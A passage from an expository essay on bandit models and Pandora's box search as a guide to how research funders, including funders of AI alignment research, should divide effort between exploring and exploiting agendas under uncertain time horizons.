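The theorem greatly reduces the amount of calculation. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain that the index replaces one problem covering all the arms with a separate problem for each arm. If each of ten agendas can be in 20 different states of evidence, together they can be in about 10 trillion combinations, but the funder would need only 200 indices.

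Weber's proof uses the fair charge to show why separate calculations are enough. Suppose a gambler must pay a charge for every period of work on an arm. Each arm's charge starts at its index. Whenever the arm's prospects worsen so much that the gambler would quit, the charge falls just far enough to keep the gambler playing, and it never rises. No policy can make a profit on average under these charges, so any policy's expected payoff is at most the expected charges paid.

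Always choosing the arm with the highest current charge maximizes the discounted total the gambler pays, because the largest charges come first. If one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5 and the other's are 20, 15, 7, 4, the gambler pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. This policy also breaks even, so its payoff equals the maximum discounted total of charges, and no other policy can do better.

### Why a less tested option can have the higher index

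The Gittins index also explains why, in Weber's comparison of two drugs, the next patient should take the drug with the lower estimated cure rate. Analysts often describe a belief about a cure rate as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) treats every cure rate as equally likely. Each cure adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. The table gives four of Weber's indices for a discount factor of 0.9.

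| Belief | Record so far, starting from Beta(1, 1) | Mean | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 3) | 1 cure, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.5163 |
| Beta(6, 7) | 5 cures, 6 failures | 0.46 | 0.5156 |
| Beta(3, 4) | 2 cures, 3 failures | 0.43 | 0.5184 |
| Beta(7, 8) | 6 cures, 7 failures | 0.47 | 0.5144 |

The drug with the Beta(2, 3) record has a lower mean than the Beta(6, 7) drug but a higher index. Only three patients have taken it, so its index is 0.12 above its mean, compared with 0.05 for the other drug.

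Weber's slides list means of 0.43 and 0.47 beside the indices 0.5163 and 0.5156, but those means appear to include the prior twice. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, labels beliefs by their beta parameters, and Weber's table makes sense only if it does the same. Its first entry, for one cure and one failure, is 0.7029. If those were observed patients added to a uniform prior, the index could not exceed about 0.702, even if the next patient revealed the cure rate exactly. The listed means are those of Beta(3, 4) and Beta(7, 8), and for those beliefs too, the less tested drug has the higher index.

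The differences between these indices are tiny. Edwards points out that choosing the wrong arm reduces the payoff only slightly when the indices are close, so a funder does not need to calculate them very precisely.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Gittins indices are easier to calculate than people often assume. Edwards computed 5,151 of them in just over four minutes for arms that either succeed or fail. The calculation is harder for more complicated payoffs and always requires a discount factor, so many people use simpler rules.

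An upper-confidence-bound rule gives each arm an optimistic but plausible value and chooses the arm with the highest. One version adds one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.60 for Beta(2, 3) and 0.59 for Beta(6, 7), so this rule also picks the less tested drug. More evidence narrows the range of plausible values and shrinks the bonus for uncertainty. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index approaches an upper percentile of the belief about the arm's mean, which is itself an upper confidence bound, as the discount factor approaches 1. The choice of percentile can decide whether the funder ever tries an agenda like B, which is either very good or worthless. The funder tries B at the 90th percentile, where it counts as 4, but never at the 75th, where it counts as 0.

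Thompson sampling, which dates from William Thompson's 1933 paper, uses chance instead. The funder draws one possible value for each arm at random from its current beliefs, then chooses the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of selection therefore equals the probability that it is the best. In the choice between A and B, the funder would have a 20% chance of trying B each year until it learned whether B was good. With a discount factor of 0.9, this strategy is worth 13.7 on average, more than the 10 from A alone but less than the 15.2 from trying B at once. The rule is easy to apply and continues to give uncertain arms a chance of selection, but it can delay a trial that is clearly worth making.

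### Conditions and omissions

The Gittins theorem requires the arms to be independent and frozen when not in use, as in the basic model. The funder must also work on one arm at a time, receive a payoff that depends only on that arm, and choose only whether to continue it, not how to work on it. The theorem also requires a constant discount factor and no final date, except in problems such as Weitzman's, which end when the searcher accepts a reward.

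A funder with a closing date therefore cannot rely on the theorem. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a fixed-horizon example in which an index rule moves to the second arm once that arm's expected payoff passes about 0.08, while the best policy would wait until about 0.12. In simulations with two arms and short horizons, though, the two policies behaved almost identically. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, also argue that the index can remain a good guide where it is no longer optimal. They cite tests on optimizing costly experiments with correlated results, in which an index rule matched or beat most alternatives.

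Weitzman called many of his own assumptions unrealistic. His model leaves out correlated rewards, new opportunities that appear during the search, risk aversion, parallel projects, binding deadlines, and rewards collected before the search ends. It also assumes that the searcher can always return to an earlier find and cannot abandon a project halfway through. Uncertain costs are less of a problem because the searcher can use the average cost, provided costs are independent of everything else.

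Accounting for some of these omissions would change the advice. If the department could research only one technology, it should choose alpha. If a project pays something while the search continues, Weitzman thought it might be best to start with a cheap, low-risk one, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose it in the end. Agenda A could be that project for a funder that can support two agendas at once.

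Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later version in which the searcher investigates a box in stages and can abandon it after any of them. Each stage has its own reservation price, and the original rules still work as long as the searcher must complete every stage before collecting the reward. Ignoring interest, suppose omega's cost of 20 were split into two payments of 10, and the first stage exposed three quarters of the failures. The expected cost would fall to 14, and omega's reservation price would rise from 140 to 240 − 14/0.2 = 170. Long shots therefore become more attractive when the funder can abandon them early. A similar rule works when some projects must come before others, provided each project has at most one direct prerequisite.

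Other features allow only approximate solutions. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives a policy that achieves at least half of the best possible value when there are deadlines. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies parallel work, in which the searcher opens a limited number of boxes at once, pays a set-up cost for each batch and waits for the results.

### Options that a funder can adopt without investigation

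In Weitzman's model, a searcher must open a box before taking its contents, but funders can often commit to an agenda on present evidence and skip the pilot. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, adds this choice to the model.

An option then has two thresholds. If the alternative is worth more than the option's reservation price, the option is not worth investigating. If the alternative is worth less than a second threshold, which Doval calls the backup value, the searcher should take the option without investigating it. Suppose a decisive study of agenda B costs 0.2 per unit of later effort. Without discounting, B's reservation price is 4 − 0.2/0.2 = 3, and its backup value is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A funder whose alternative is agenda A, worth 1, should pay for the study. If the alternative were worth only 0.1, the funder should adopt B without the study, because discovering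 that B was worthless would save too little to cover the study's cost.

With several options, being able to choose one without investigating it can reverse Weitzman's order. In Doval's example, a student has offers from two schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. Their reservation prices are 4 and 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. But a student who visits B first and finds it worthless can accept A without visiting it, which saves the cost of the second visit. Starting with B is worth 2.63 on average, starting with A 2.56, and accepting A without any visits 2.50. In research, this could mean piloting the weaker agenda first, if the stronger one is safe enough to adopt on present evidence.

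When Doval adds a third school, the best order for the first two depends on what the student finds at the third. An index calculated separately for each option can't capture this dependence, so index rules are not optimal in general. Weitzman's rule is still optimal in special cases, such as when all options cost the same to investigate, have the same average reward, and differ only in how widely their rewards are spread.

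Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is simpler to decide in advance which options to investigate and which to adopt on present evidence alone. The best plan of this kind always achieves at least 80% of the highest possible value.

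## How large a share of effort to spend on exploration

An index rule ranks agendas but does not determine how much money to set aside for exploration as a whole. Funders often have to decide that early, when they set a budget. The best exploration share, meaning the fraction of total effort spent on exploration, depends largely on how much better the best agendas are than typical ones.

### A simple model

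Suppose a funder has N units of effort. It uses c units to evaluate each of k agendas, learns exactly what each one is worth, and spends the remaining N − ck units on the best. Evaluating more agendas tends to turn up a better one, but leaves less effort to spend on it.

Suppose also that the agendas' values follow a Pareto distribution. If the lowest possible value is 1, the chance that an agenda is worth more than x is:

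P(V > x) = x^(−α)

The tail exponent, α, determines how common extreme values are. About one agenda in 32 is worth more than 10 if α is 1.5, but only one in 1,000 is if α is 3. Statisticians call a distribution with many extreme values fat-tailed.

The best of k agendas usually has about the value that one agenda in k exceeds. Setting x^(−α), the share of agendas with a value above x, equal to 1/k gives x = k^(1/α), so the best value grows in proportion to k^(1/α). Evaluating twice as many agendas raises the best value by 59% if α is 1.5, and by 26% if α is 3.

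The funder's payoff is therefore proportional to k^(1/α) × (N − ck). If s = ck/N is the exploration share, this is proportional to:

s^(1/α) × (1 − s)

At the best share, a small increase in s raises the first factor by the same percentage as it lowers the second. This means that 1/(αs) = 1/(1 − s), which gives:

s = 1/(1 + α)

The best exploration share is 40% if α is 1.5 and 25% if α is 3. If α is 1.5 and a funder has 100 units and each evaluation costs one unit, the funder should evaluate 40 agendas and spend the remaining 60 units on the best one. That agenda would be worth about 31 per unit on average, compared with 3 for an agenda picked at random.

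The formula doesn't include the budget or the cost of an evaluation, so the share stays the same when either changes. A funder with ten times the budget should evaluate ten times as many agendas, and a funder whose evaluations cost twice as much should evaluate half as many. The formula is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable if the funder can afford only a few evaluations.

The table shows how much of the maximum payoff the funder would get with other shares.

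| Exploration share | Payoff if α = 1.5 | Payoff if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 74% |
| 10% | 60% | 88% |
| 15% | 74% | 96% |
| 25% | 91% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 94% |
| 60% | 87% | 71% |

A funder that does not know which α is right can choose any share between 25% and 40% and lose no more than 9% of the maximum. A share of 10% is much riskier because it loses 40% if the tail is fat.

### Diminishing returns to the best agenda

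The model assumes that the sixtieth unit spent on the best agenda achieves as much as the first. In practice, an agenda may run short of good researchers or easy problems. Suppose that n units of work on an agenda produce n^γ times its value, where γ is between 0 and 1. The best exploration share is then:

s = 1/(1 + αγ)

If γ is 0.5, the share rises to 57% for an α of 1.5 and to 40% for an α of 3. The funder gives up less by exploring, because the last units of effort would have achieved little in the best agenda.

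*Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of research grants, reports that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one grant of twice the size. If the same ratio held at every scale, γ would be about 0.74, and the best exploration shares would be 47% and 31%. These figures are only illustrative, because the grants went to individual researchers and an agenda can absorb far more money than one person.

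If returns diminish, the funder might also divide the remaining effort among several good agendas. The formula changes little if a few agendas receive most of the effort, because in a Pareto distribution the values of the top few all grow at about the same rate as k increases.

Exploration should get more than half the budget only if αγ is less than 1. Without diminishing returns, this would require α to be below 1, which would make the average value of an agenda infinite. Research cannot be worth an unlimited amount, so a tail that fat can only be an approximation over a limited range. A more plausible case for spending over half on exploration would combine a fat tail with strongly diminishing returns.

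The model also leaves out factors that could raise or lower the share. Exploration is worth more if other funders can use the results, or if the evaluations themselves produce useful research, as the first year of work on agenda B sometimes does. It is worth less if some agendas could do harm that an evaluation might miss.

### Fat tails and thin tails

Some arguments suggest that the value of research agendas has a fat tail, but they are not conclusive. Suppose an agenda doubles in value each time it overcomes an obstacle, and about 35% of agendas get past each one. A few agendas will double many times, and the values will roughly follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5. If an agenda's value is instead the product of many independent factors, such as the quality of the idea, the team and the timing, the values will be closer to a log-normal distribution. A log-normal distribution can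 also produce very large successes, but its tail eventually becomes thinner than that of any Pareto distribution, and the best exploration share falls as the budget grows.

Agenda B is an extreme case, because it can never be worth more than 4. Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort and can choose among many independent agendas like B. It takes one unit to find out whether an agenda is good, and the funder can fall back on A if none is. If the funder has to decide in advance how many to evaluate, the best number is 12, which gives an expected total value of about 334. With 1,000 units, the best number is only 23, or 2.3% of the budget. The share falls because further evaluations add little once the funder is almost sure to find one good agenda.

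The funder does even better if it evaluates the agendas one at a time and stops at the first good one, as in Weitzman's model. It then needs five evaluations on average and can expect a total of about 380 from its 100 units.

Values that follow a normal distribution have no upper limit, but very high values are extremely rare. If agendas are worth 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each evaluation again takes one unit, the best share for exploration is about 12% for a funder with 100 units and 8% for one with 1,000.

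Some of the best measurements of tails come from internet companies, which run thousands of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found that the distribution of improvements at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had an extremely fat tail. A change to a search engine is much smaller than a research agenda, and a company can measure its effect within weeks, but the finding shows that a few ideas can account for much of the gain even when most look like routine adjustments.

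### Errors in evaluation

A funder rarely learns exactly what an agenda is worth, so if it picks the one with the best result out of many, that agenda is probably good but has probably been lucky too. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use the results of many experiments to correct the estimate for each one, which usually lowers the estimates for the apparent winners. The corrected estimates are more realistic, but the funder may still have missed a better agenda.

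In the normal example, the best of ten agendas is worth 1.77 on average. If the correlation between estimated and true values is only 0.5, the agenda with the highest estimate is worth 1.38, so the funder gains half as much from choosing among the ten.

Errors in the estimates do less damage when the tail is fat, because an agenda worth far more than the rest will usually still rank near the top. Suppose the values follow a Pareto distribution and the errors are log-normal, with about two thirds of the estimates within a factor of two of the truth. If the funder evaluates many agendas, the errors reduce its payoff by about 11% when α is 1.5 and 38% when α is 3, which gives the thinner tail. The errors don't change the best exploration share in either case, because they reduce the payoff by the same percentage whichever share the funder chooses.

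The funder could also spend more on each evaluation. Suppose it doubles the cost, which halves the variance of the errors (on a logarithmic scale) but also halves the number of agendas it can evaluate. The payoff falls by about a third if α is 1.5 and stays roughly the same if α is 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, similarly conclude that product experimenters should run many small tests when the tail is very fat and a few large ones when it is thinner.

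All this assumes that extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes. If they are more common, the highest estimates will come mostly from errors, and evaluating more agendas will soon stop improving the funder's choice. Better evaluations would then be more useful than a larger exploration budget.

### A simulated optimum of 15%

Balija and Sahoo (2026), in *Explore-Then-Commit with Intelligent Dynamic Expertise Amplification*, used simulation to look for the best exploration share. They report an optimum of 15% and describe it as a guideline that applies across fields, including healthcare research and climate science.

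Balija and Sahoo simulated researchers who choose among several directions over 100 steps. Under an explore-then-commit rule, a researcher tries different directions for a fixed share of the steps and then stays with the best one. The reward is a weighted sum of steady progress (70%), breakthroughs (25%) and chance discoveries (5%). They chose these weights to reflect the intuition that most research progress is incremental.

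In the main comparison, with 100 simulated researchers per rule, exploring for 10% of the steps produced the highest average reward, 15.47. The averages were 15.15 for a 15% share, 15.14 for 20% and 15.09 for 40%. The gap between 10% and 40% is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.34, so the simulation is too imprecise to show which of these shares is best. The evidence against very low shares is stronger, since exploring for 5% of the steps produced an average of 13.97 and not exploring at all produced 7.41.

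The simulation favours early commitment because researchers become more productive the longer they work in one direction. Repeated switching loses some of that benefit, which helps to explain why the explore-then-commit rules with exploration shares of 10% or more beat Thompson sampling (13.93) and an upper-confidence-bound rule (12.54). The reward for each step is also capped, so no direction can be hundreds of times better than the others. If rewards had fatter tails, a longer search might have been worthwhile.

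Balija and Sahoo varied their main settings by about 20%, keeping the same basic assumptions about expertise and rewards, and found that the best share of effort to spend on exploration usually stayed between 10% and 20%. Their simulations also suggest that this share is roughly proportional to √(K/T), where K is the number of directions and T is the number of steps. If so, a researcher with four times as many steps should spend half as large a share on exploration, and no single percentage could suit every field.

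The paper's two main tests on educational data also cannot show whether another share would have done better, because the rule always explored for 10% of the rounds. For a separate classroom result, the paper gives the effect size as 0.03 in one place and 3.02 in another.

### How structural biology labs divided their trials

In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo used laboratory records to study how researchers in the Protein Structure Initiative handled the same choice. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran this $1.3 billion programme from 2000 to 2015. Its labs tried to determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which researchers use in designing drugs. They carried out 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed.

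Determining protein structures fits a bandit model unusually well. Each protein is an arm, and each trial is a pull of that arm. The lab learns whether the trial succeeded, but only the first success on a protein earns a reward, because determining the same structure again adds little. Trials on proteins with similar properties tend to succeed or fail together, so the labs used machine learning to predict which proteins were promising.

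Zhuo analysed the four largest labs, which ran 85% of the trials. Every protein received at least one trial, and at least half received only one. First trials made up 11% of all trials at the Joint Center for Structural Genomics in California, and 40%, 45% and 49% at the other three labs. This is only a rough measure of the exploration share, because a first trial may succeed and a second may still teach the lab a lot. But it shows how much the share can differ between labs with the same funder and the same kind of work.

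To find out how the labs chose, Zhuo compared their daily decisions with the predictions of ten rules. The best fit at all four labs was an upper-confidence-bound rule modified to gradually lower the priority of proteins that the lab has not worked on recently. When Zhuo fitted this rule to earlier years and tested it on later ones, it gave an average probability of 73% to 87% to the trials the labs ran and below 1% to those they did not. The labs did not use a formal algorithm, but people familiar with their decisions described an approach consistent with this rule.

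Zhuo then simulated what would have happened from 2005 to 2015 if the labs had used other rules. Zhuo measured rewards by what each lab appeared to value, such as novelty or medical importance. At the Californian lab, trying every new protein once and then choosing the most promising would have increased the total reward by 28%. At the other three labs, no alternative did better than the rule that best described the lab's own choices.

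The 28% gain may have little to do with exploration. A greedy rule, which always picks the trial with the highest expected reward and never explores for its own sake, would have increased the same lab's reward by about 25%. But at two other labs the greedy rule would have earned only 29% and 35% as much as the labs' usual approach, and at the fourth, whose records were less reliable, its total would have been slightly negative.

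*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2023) used an earlier version of the model to estimate that, without exploration, the labs would have produced 51% fewer structures and 57% fewer citations. Removing machine learning, which accounted for about 3% of the funding, would have reduced structures by only 7% and citations by 9%.

Perfect information would have been worth much more than a better rule. If the labs had known each protein's chance of success from the start, a greedy rule would have raised their rewards by 78% in California, 91% in Illinois and 128% in New Jersey. But when Zhuo added large errors to the predictions, the greedy rule lost about 60% of its reward in Illinois and 70% in New Jersey. The exploration rule lost only 5% and 12%, although it had earned less with perfect information.

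All these results come from a simulation in which another statistical model, trained on the labs' own records, determines which trials succeed. Zhuo also took the list of proteins as given, so the study cannot show whether the labs should have searched for different projects. A research agenda is much harder to assess than a protein, because it takes years and rarely ends in a clear success or failure.

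### Funding terms and exploration

Researchers may not choose the exploration share that is best for science. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes a model by Munafò and Higginson in which researchers choose the work that most helps their careers. The researchers in the model spend most of their effort looking for novel results and run small studies with only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect. Small studies can make sense when a few effects are very large, but these researchers choose them because journals and employers reward striking results, even unreliable ones.

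The terms of a grant can also affect how much researchers explore. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two groups of US life scientists. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation that gave them long-term support, let them change direction and tolerated some early failure. The other relied on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals.

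Azoulay and colleagues could not randomly assign scientists to the two systems, so they compared HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records most resembled the investigators'. They also compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments. They estimated that the HHMI programme increased the number of articles its investigators published by 39%, and the number of those articles among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

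HHMI investigators also moved into newer topics, and more of their papers were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If they were taking greater risks, one would expect more failures as well as more major successes.

The main difficulty is selection. HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and its reviewers may notice promise that does not yet appear in a publication record. Weighting the comparison group cannot correct for that. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, so some of the difference may reflect larger budgets rather than freedom to explore. Selection alone is a less convincing explanation for the higher rate of failures, since picking better scientists should not produce more poorly cited papers. But the study compares two packages of funding terms, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from exploration.

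## How the length of the time horizon changes the calculation

The Pareto model gives the same exploration share for any budget, because a larger search can always find a better agenda. A funder with only a few agendas to choose from has to pay more attention to how much time is left, which it may not know.

### A hazard rate works like a discount rate

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the research stops mattering, perhaps because AI systems arrive that make it unnecessary or too late. Agenda A's payoff is certain to count this year, and counts with probability 0.9 next year and 0.81 the year after. A's expected total payoff is 10, the same as with a discount factor of 0.9. Every plan has the same expected value under this risk as under that discount factor, so B's Gittins index is also 2.86 for a funder that faces the risk but does not discount.

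The chance per year that the research stops mattering is the hazard rate. If it is constant at h, the chance that the research still matters after t years is e^(−ht), as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain. Interest at rate i reduces the value of a later payoff by a further factor of e^(−it). Multiplying the two gives:

e^(−ht) × e^(−it) = e^(−(h + i)t)

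The funder can therefore add the hazard rate to the interest rate. Suppose it discounts at 5% and expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, at a hazard rate of 20%. It should then plan as if its discount rate were 25%. These are continuous rates, so a hazard rate of 20% means an 18% chance that transformative AI arrives within a year. Weitzman mentions that the discount factor in his own model can similarly be read as the chance that an investigation does not end in a catastrophic accident.

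Exploration can be worthwhile even when the hazard rate is high. If one year of work settles whether B is good, the funder should start with B as long as the chance of getting another year is above 25%. Tests that take more time or effort need a longer horizon. For example, the standard pilot of B was worth running only if the total effort available was at least about 39 units.

### Weitzman's example at 20%

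Weitzman's research department was choosing between the alpha and omega technologies at an interest rate of 10% per period. The table shows what happens if the rate is 20%, whether because of interest, hazard or both.

| | 10% per period | 20% per period |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's reservation price | 55.8 | 49.6 |
| Omega's reservation price | 58.0 | 30.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with alpha | 55.9 | 49.6 |
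| Value of the best plan that starts with omega | 56.3 | 40.9 |

The department should now start with alpha and never develop omega, because even alpha's poorer outcome of 55 is above omega's reservation price of 30.0. The order reverses at a discount rate of about 10.8%, so with interest at 10%, a 1% chance each period of reaching the end of the horizon would be enough to put alpha first. Choosing the wrong order reduces the total very little at that rate, but at 20% it reduces it by 8.7, more than a sixth.

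Omega falls behind because it is slow, not because it is unlikely to succeed. If omega took one period instead of two, its reservation price at 20% would be 60.0, and it would still go first. A department facing a high hazard rate should therefore avoid slow projects, but it can still try a long shot that gives a quick answer.

### How long to persist without a breakthrough

In Weitzman's model, the searcher knows how long each project will take. A research funder may have to decide whether to continue an agenda that has produced nothing so far. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses this choice. It is mainly about several players who learn from each other's results, but its model also covers a single player.

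One arm is safe and yields s a year. The other is risky. If it is good, it produces breakthroughs at random times, averaging λ a year, and yields g a year on average. If it is bad, it never produces anything. One example is a new drug that is either highly effective or useless. The first breakthrough proves that the arm is good, and every year without one makes that less likely.

Suppose arm A is safe and yields 1 a year, while arm B is risky. If B is good, it produces a breakthrough worth 8 every two years on average, so λ = 0.5 and g = 4. The odds that B is good start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and are multiplied by e^(−0.5t) after t years without a breakthrough. After two years without one, the probability that B is good has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

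The funder should give up when B's current payoff plus the value of a possible breakthrough no longer matches what A pays. If p is the probability that B is good, B pays gp a year on average. A breakthrough arrives at rate λp and reveals that the funder can earn g − s more per year than with A. That extra income is worth (g − s)/r, where r is the interest rate plus the hazard rate. At the cut-off belief, the two sides are equal:

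gp + λp(g − s)/r = s

With the numbers for A and B, and with μ = r/λ, this gives:

p = μ/(4μ + 3)

The table shows the results for three values of r. The effective horizon is 1/r, which equals the expected time left if there is no interest.

| r | Effective horizon | Cut-off belief | Longest time on B without a breakthrough | Chance of giving up on a good B | Average value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
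| 5% | 20 years | 2.9% | 4.2 years | 12% | 1.39 |
| 25% | 4 years | 10.0% | 1.6 years | 44% | 1.16 |
| 55% | 1.8 years | 14.9% | 0.7 years | 70% | 1.06 |

A funder that cares only about the current payoff would never start on B, because B's current payoff is below A's whenever p is under 25%. A funder that values later payoffs should start on B unless r is at least 150%, which means an effective horizon of eight months or less. But if its horizon is short, it gains little by trying B and will usually give up before a good B has had time to succeed.

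The cut-off depends only on the ratio of r to λ, so quick feedback can make up for a short horizon. If breakthroughs came four times as often and each was worth a quarter as much, the chance of giving up on a good B at r = 55% would fall from 70% to 29%. The model assumes that a worthless agenda never produces a false breakthrough, which favors B. If it sometimes did, the funder would need more time to be sure.

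### The share of effort and the amount

In the table, the longest time the funder would spend on an unsuccessful B falls steadily as the horizon shortens, but as a share of the effective horizon it rises from 21% to 41% and then dips to 39%. So with a shorter horizon, it can be best to explore for less time in total but for a larger share of the effective horizon.

Explore-then-commit rules show the difference more clearly. Suppose a funder has n rounds, in which it tries two arms equally often and then commits to the one with the better average. Results vary with a standard deviation of 1, and one arm is better by Δ = 0.5, though the funder does not know which. A standard textbook rule sets the number of trials per arm, m, to minimize an upper bound on regret:

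m = (4/Δ²) × ln(nΔ²/4), rounded up, with a minimum of 1

The test takes 2m rounds in total. Under this rule, the test's share of the rounds first rises and then falls as the horizon shortens, largely because the bound overstates the chance of choosing the wrong arm. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) gives a formula for the expected regret itself, treating the difference between the two averages as normally distributed. The last column of the table shows the values that minimize that regret, ignoring the need for equal numbers of trials.

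| Total rounds | Test rounds under the textbook rule | Test rounds that minimize expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134 (13%) | 76 (8%) |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 23 (23%) |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) |
| 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 5 (31%) |

With 100 rounds, the textbook rule tests for far too long, and its expected regret is about 15.5, compared with 10.2 for the better rule. As the horizon shortens, the better rule uses fewer test rounds, but they make up a larger share of the total.

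Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that the best share of rounds to spend on testing never exceeds one third, whatever the difference between the arms or the noise in the results. When evidence is weak, the chance of choosing the better arm starts at about one half and rises roughly in proportion to √M after M rounds of testing. The funder benefits from this improvement in the remaining n − M rounds, so the gain is roughly proportional to √M × (n − M), which is highest at M = n/3. This has the same form as the Pareto model with a tail exponent of 2. With a longer horizon, the funder can become almost certain which arm is better, and the best share falls because further tests add little.

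Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, reach a similar result for companies that test two versions of a web page. They used 2,101 past tests to estimate how much the two versions usually differ. By their formula, a site that expects 1,000 visitors should test on about 250 of them, or 25%. A site that expects 100,000 should test on about 4,570, or less than 5%. Over long horizons, the best test size grows with the square root of the number of visitors.

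Conventional significance tests don't account for the horizon. In the example with 100,000 visitors, a standard calculation requires testing on nearly 37,000 of them. With that test, the site would choose the worse page 3.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller test, but it would get 476 fewer clicks overall because so many visitors would see the worse page during the test. In a second example, about display advertising, the standard test needs more than nine million people when only one million are available.

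With a short horizon, a funder can also have a poor chance of choosing correctly, even if it tests the right amount. Kawato and Sakaguchi simulated a choice about a job-training programme, using data from a US experiment in which earnings varied enormously. With 1,000 people, the best test used 330 of them and still led to the wrong choice 43% of the time. Testing half the people reduced this to 41%, but the added losses from testing more people outweighed the gain.

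The one-third limit applies only to a choice between two arms. Kawato and Sakaguchi find no general limit for three or more arms if some have even slightly noisier results than others.

A funder can also avoid a single, final commitment. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) studied two arms when the size of the difference between them is known. Over a very long horizon, a test of fixed length has eight times the regret of the best rule that can switch at any time. A test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough still has twice the regret. But even a large difference in regret can be small relative to the total reward. In Feit and Berman's web page example, Thompson sampling, which never commits, earned only 0.2% more clicks than the best test.

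### Payoffs along the way and payoffs at the end

All these calculations count payoffs during the test as well as after it. In a related problem, best-arm identification, only the final choice counts. A funder in this position should keep testing until it has to choose, so its exploration share is 100%. In the example with 100 rounds, testing for all 100 instead of 23 reduces the chance of choosing the worse arm from 12% to 0.6%.

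Alignment research for much more capable AI also has a payoff at the end, because its value depends on which methods are ready when developers need them. But researchers have to develop those methods beforehand, and a year spent on one agenda can't be spent on another. If every year of work adds to what is ready at the end, the calculation is the same as for payoffs along the way. A year's work counts only if the funder reaches that year before the end comes, so the hazard rate reduces its expected value by the same amount as it would for a payoff received that year.

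The calculation changes if unfinished work is worthless. Suppose the funder knows it has five years, and a method is usable only after four years of work. It can still try B for a year and, if B fails, switch to A and finish it. This plan is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 on average, compared with 5 for A alone. With four years, a failed trial of B would leave too little time to finish A, so starting with B would be worth only 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 on average. The funder should then choose A, which is worth 4. If partial work counted, starting with B would still be better, at 5.6.

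Alignment is mostly closer to this accumulating model than to best-arm identification. Some alignment work, such as correcting the outputs of current models, is also useful while research continues. Best-arm identification fits a narrower decision, such as a developer's choice between several finished methods just before deploying a system.

### A known deadline and an uncertain one

A funder facing a known deadline should give up slightly sooner than one facing a constant hazard rate with the same expected time left. In the breakthrough model without interest, the funder can replace 1/r in the cut-off formula with the number of years remaining. With exactly 20 years left, it should give up on B after 3.8 years without a breakthrough, compared with 4.2 years at a hazard rate of 5%. With exactly four years, it should give up after 1.2 years instead of 1.6. The difference arises because a breakthrough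 becomes less useful as a deadline approaches, whereas with a constant hazard rate the expected time left stays the same for as long as the research still matters.

A funder may not know the hazard rate either. Suppose it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 50% a year, which gives an expected two years, or 5%, which gives 20 years. The average rate is 27.5%. If the funder treated this average as certain, it would expect only 3.6 years and a 6% chance of still having time after ten years. It should instead expect 11 years and a 31% chance. Fedus and colleagues explain that the correct method is to calculate the chance of survival under each possible rate and then average those chances.

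Each year that passes without the end coming is evidence for the lower rate. The expected hazard rate in this example falls from 27.5% at the start to 18% after two years and 9% after five. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that a person's ranking of the options may change when the hazard rate changes over time.

This affects how long the funder should persist with B. If it treated the average rate as certain and constant, it would abandon B for good after 1.5 years without a breakthrough. The best plan is instead to work on B full-time for about 2.1 years, then move most of the effort to A and continue B part-time. If B still hasn't succeeded, the total work on it should reach about 3.1 years by the fifth year and 4 years by the tenth. The cut-off belief falls along with the expected hazard rate, so more work on B becomes worthwhile as a long horizon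 looks more likely.

This example assumes that the funder learns about the hazard rate only by waiting. A funder that also followed progress in AI could lower its estimate of the time left, and might then have to abandon B sooner than planned.

### Agendas with different deadlines

Some agendas may expire before others, for example if they depend on a team or dataset that won't be available later. *Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Berger, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) gives each box in Weitzman's model a known deadline.

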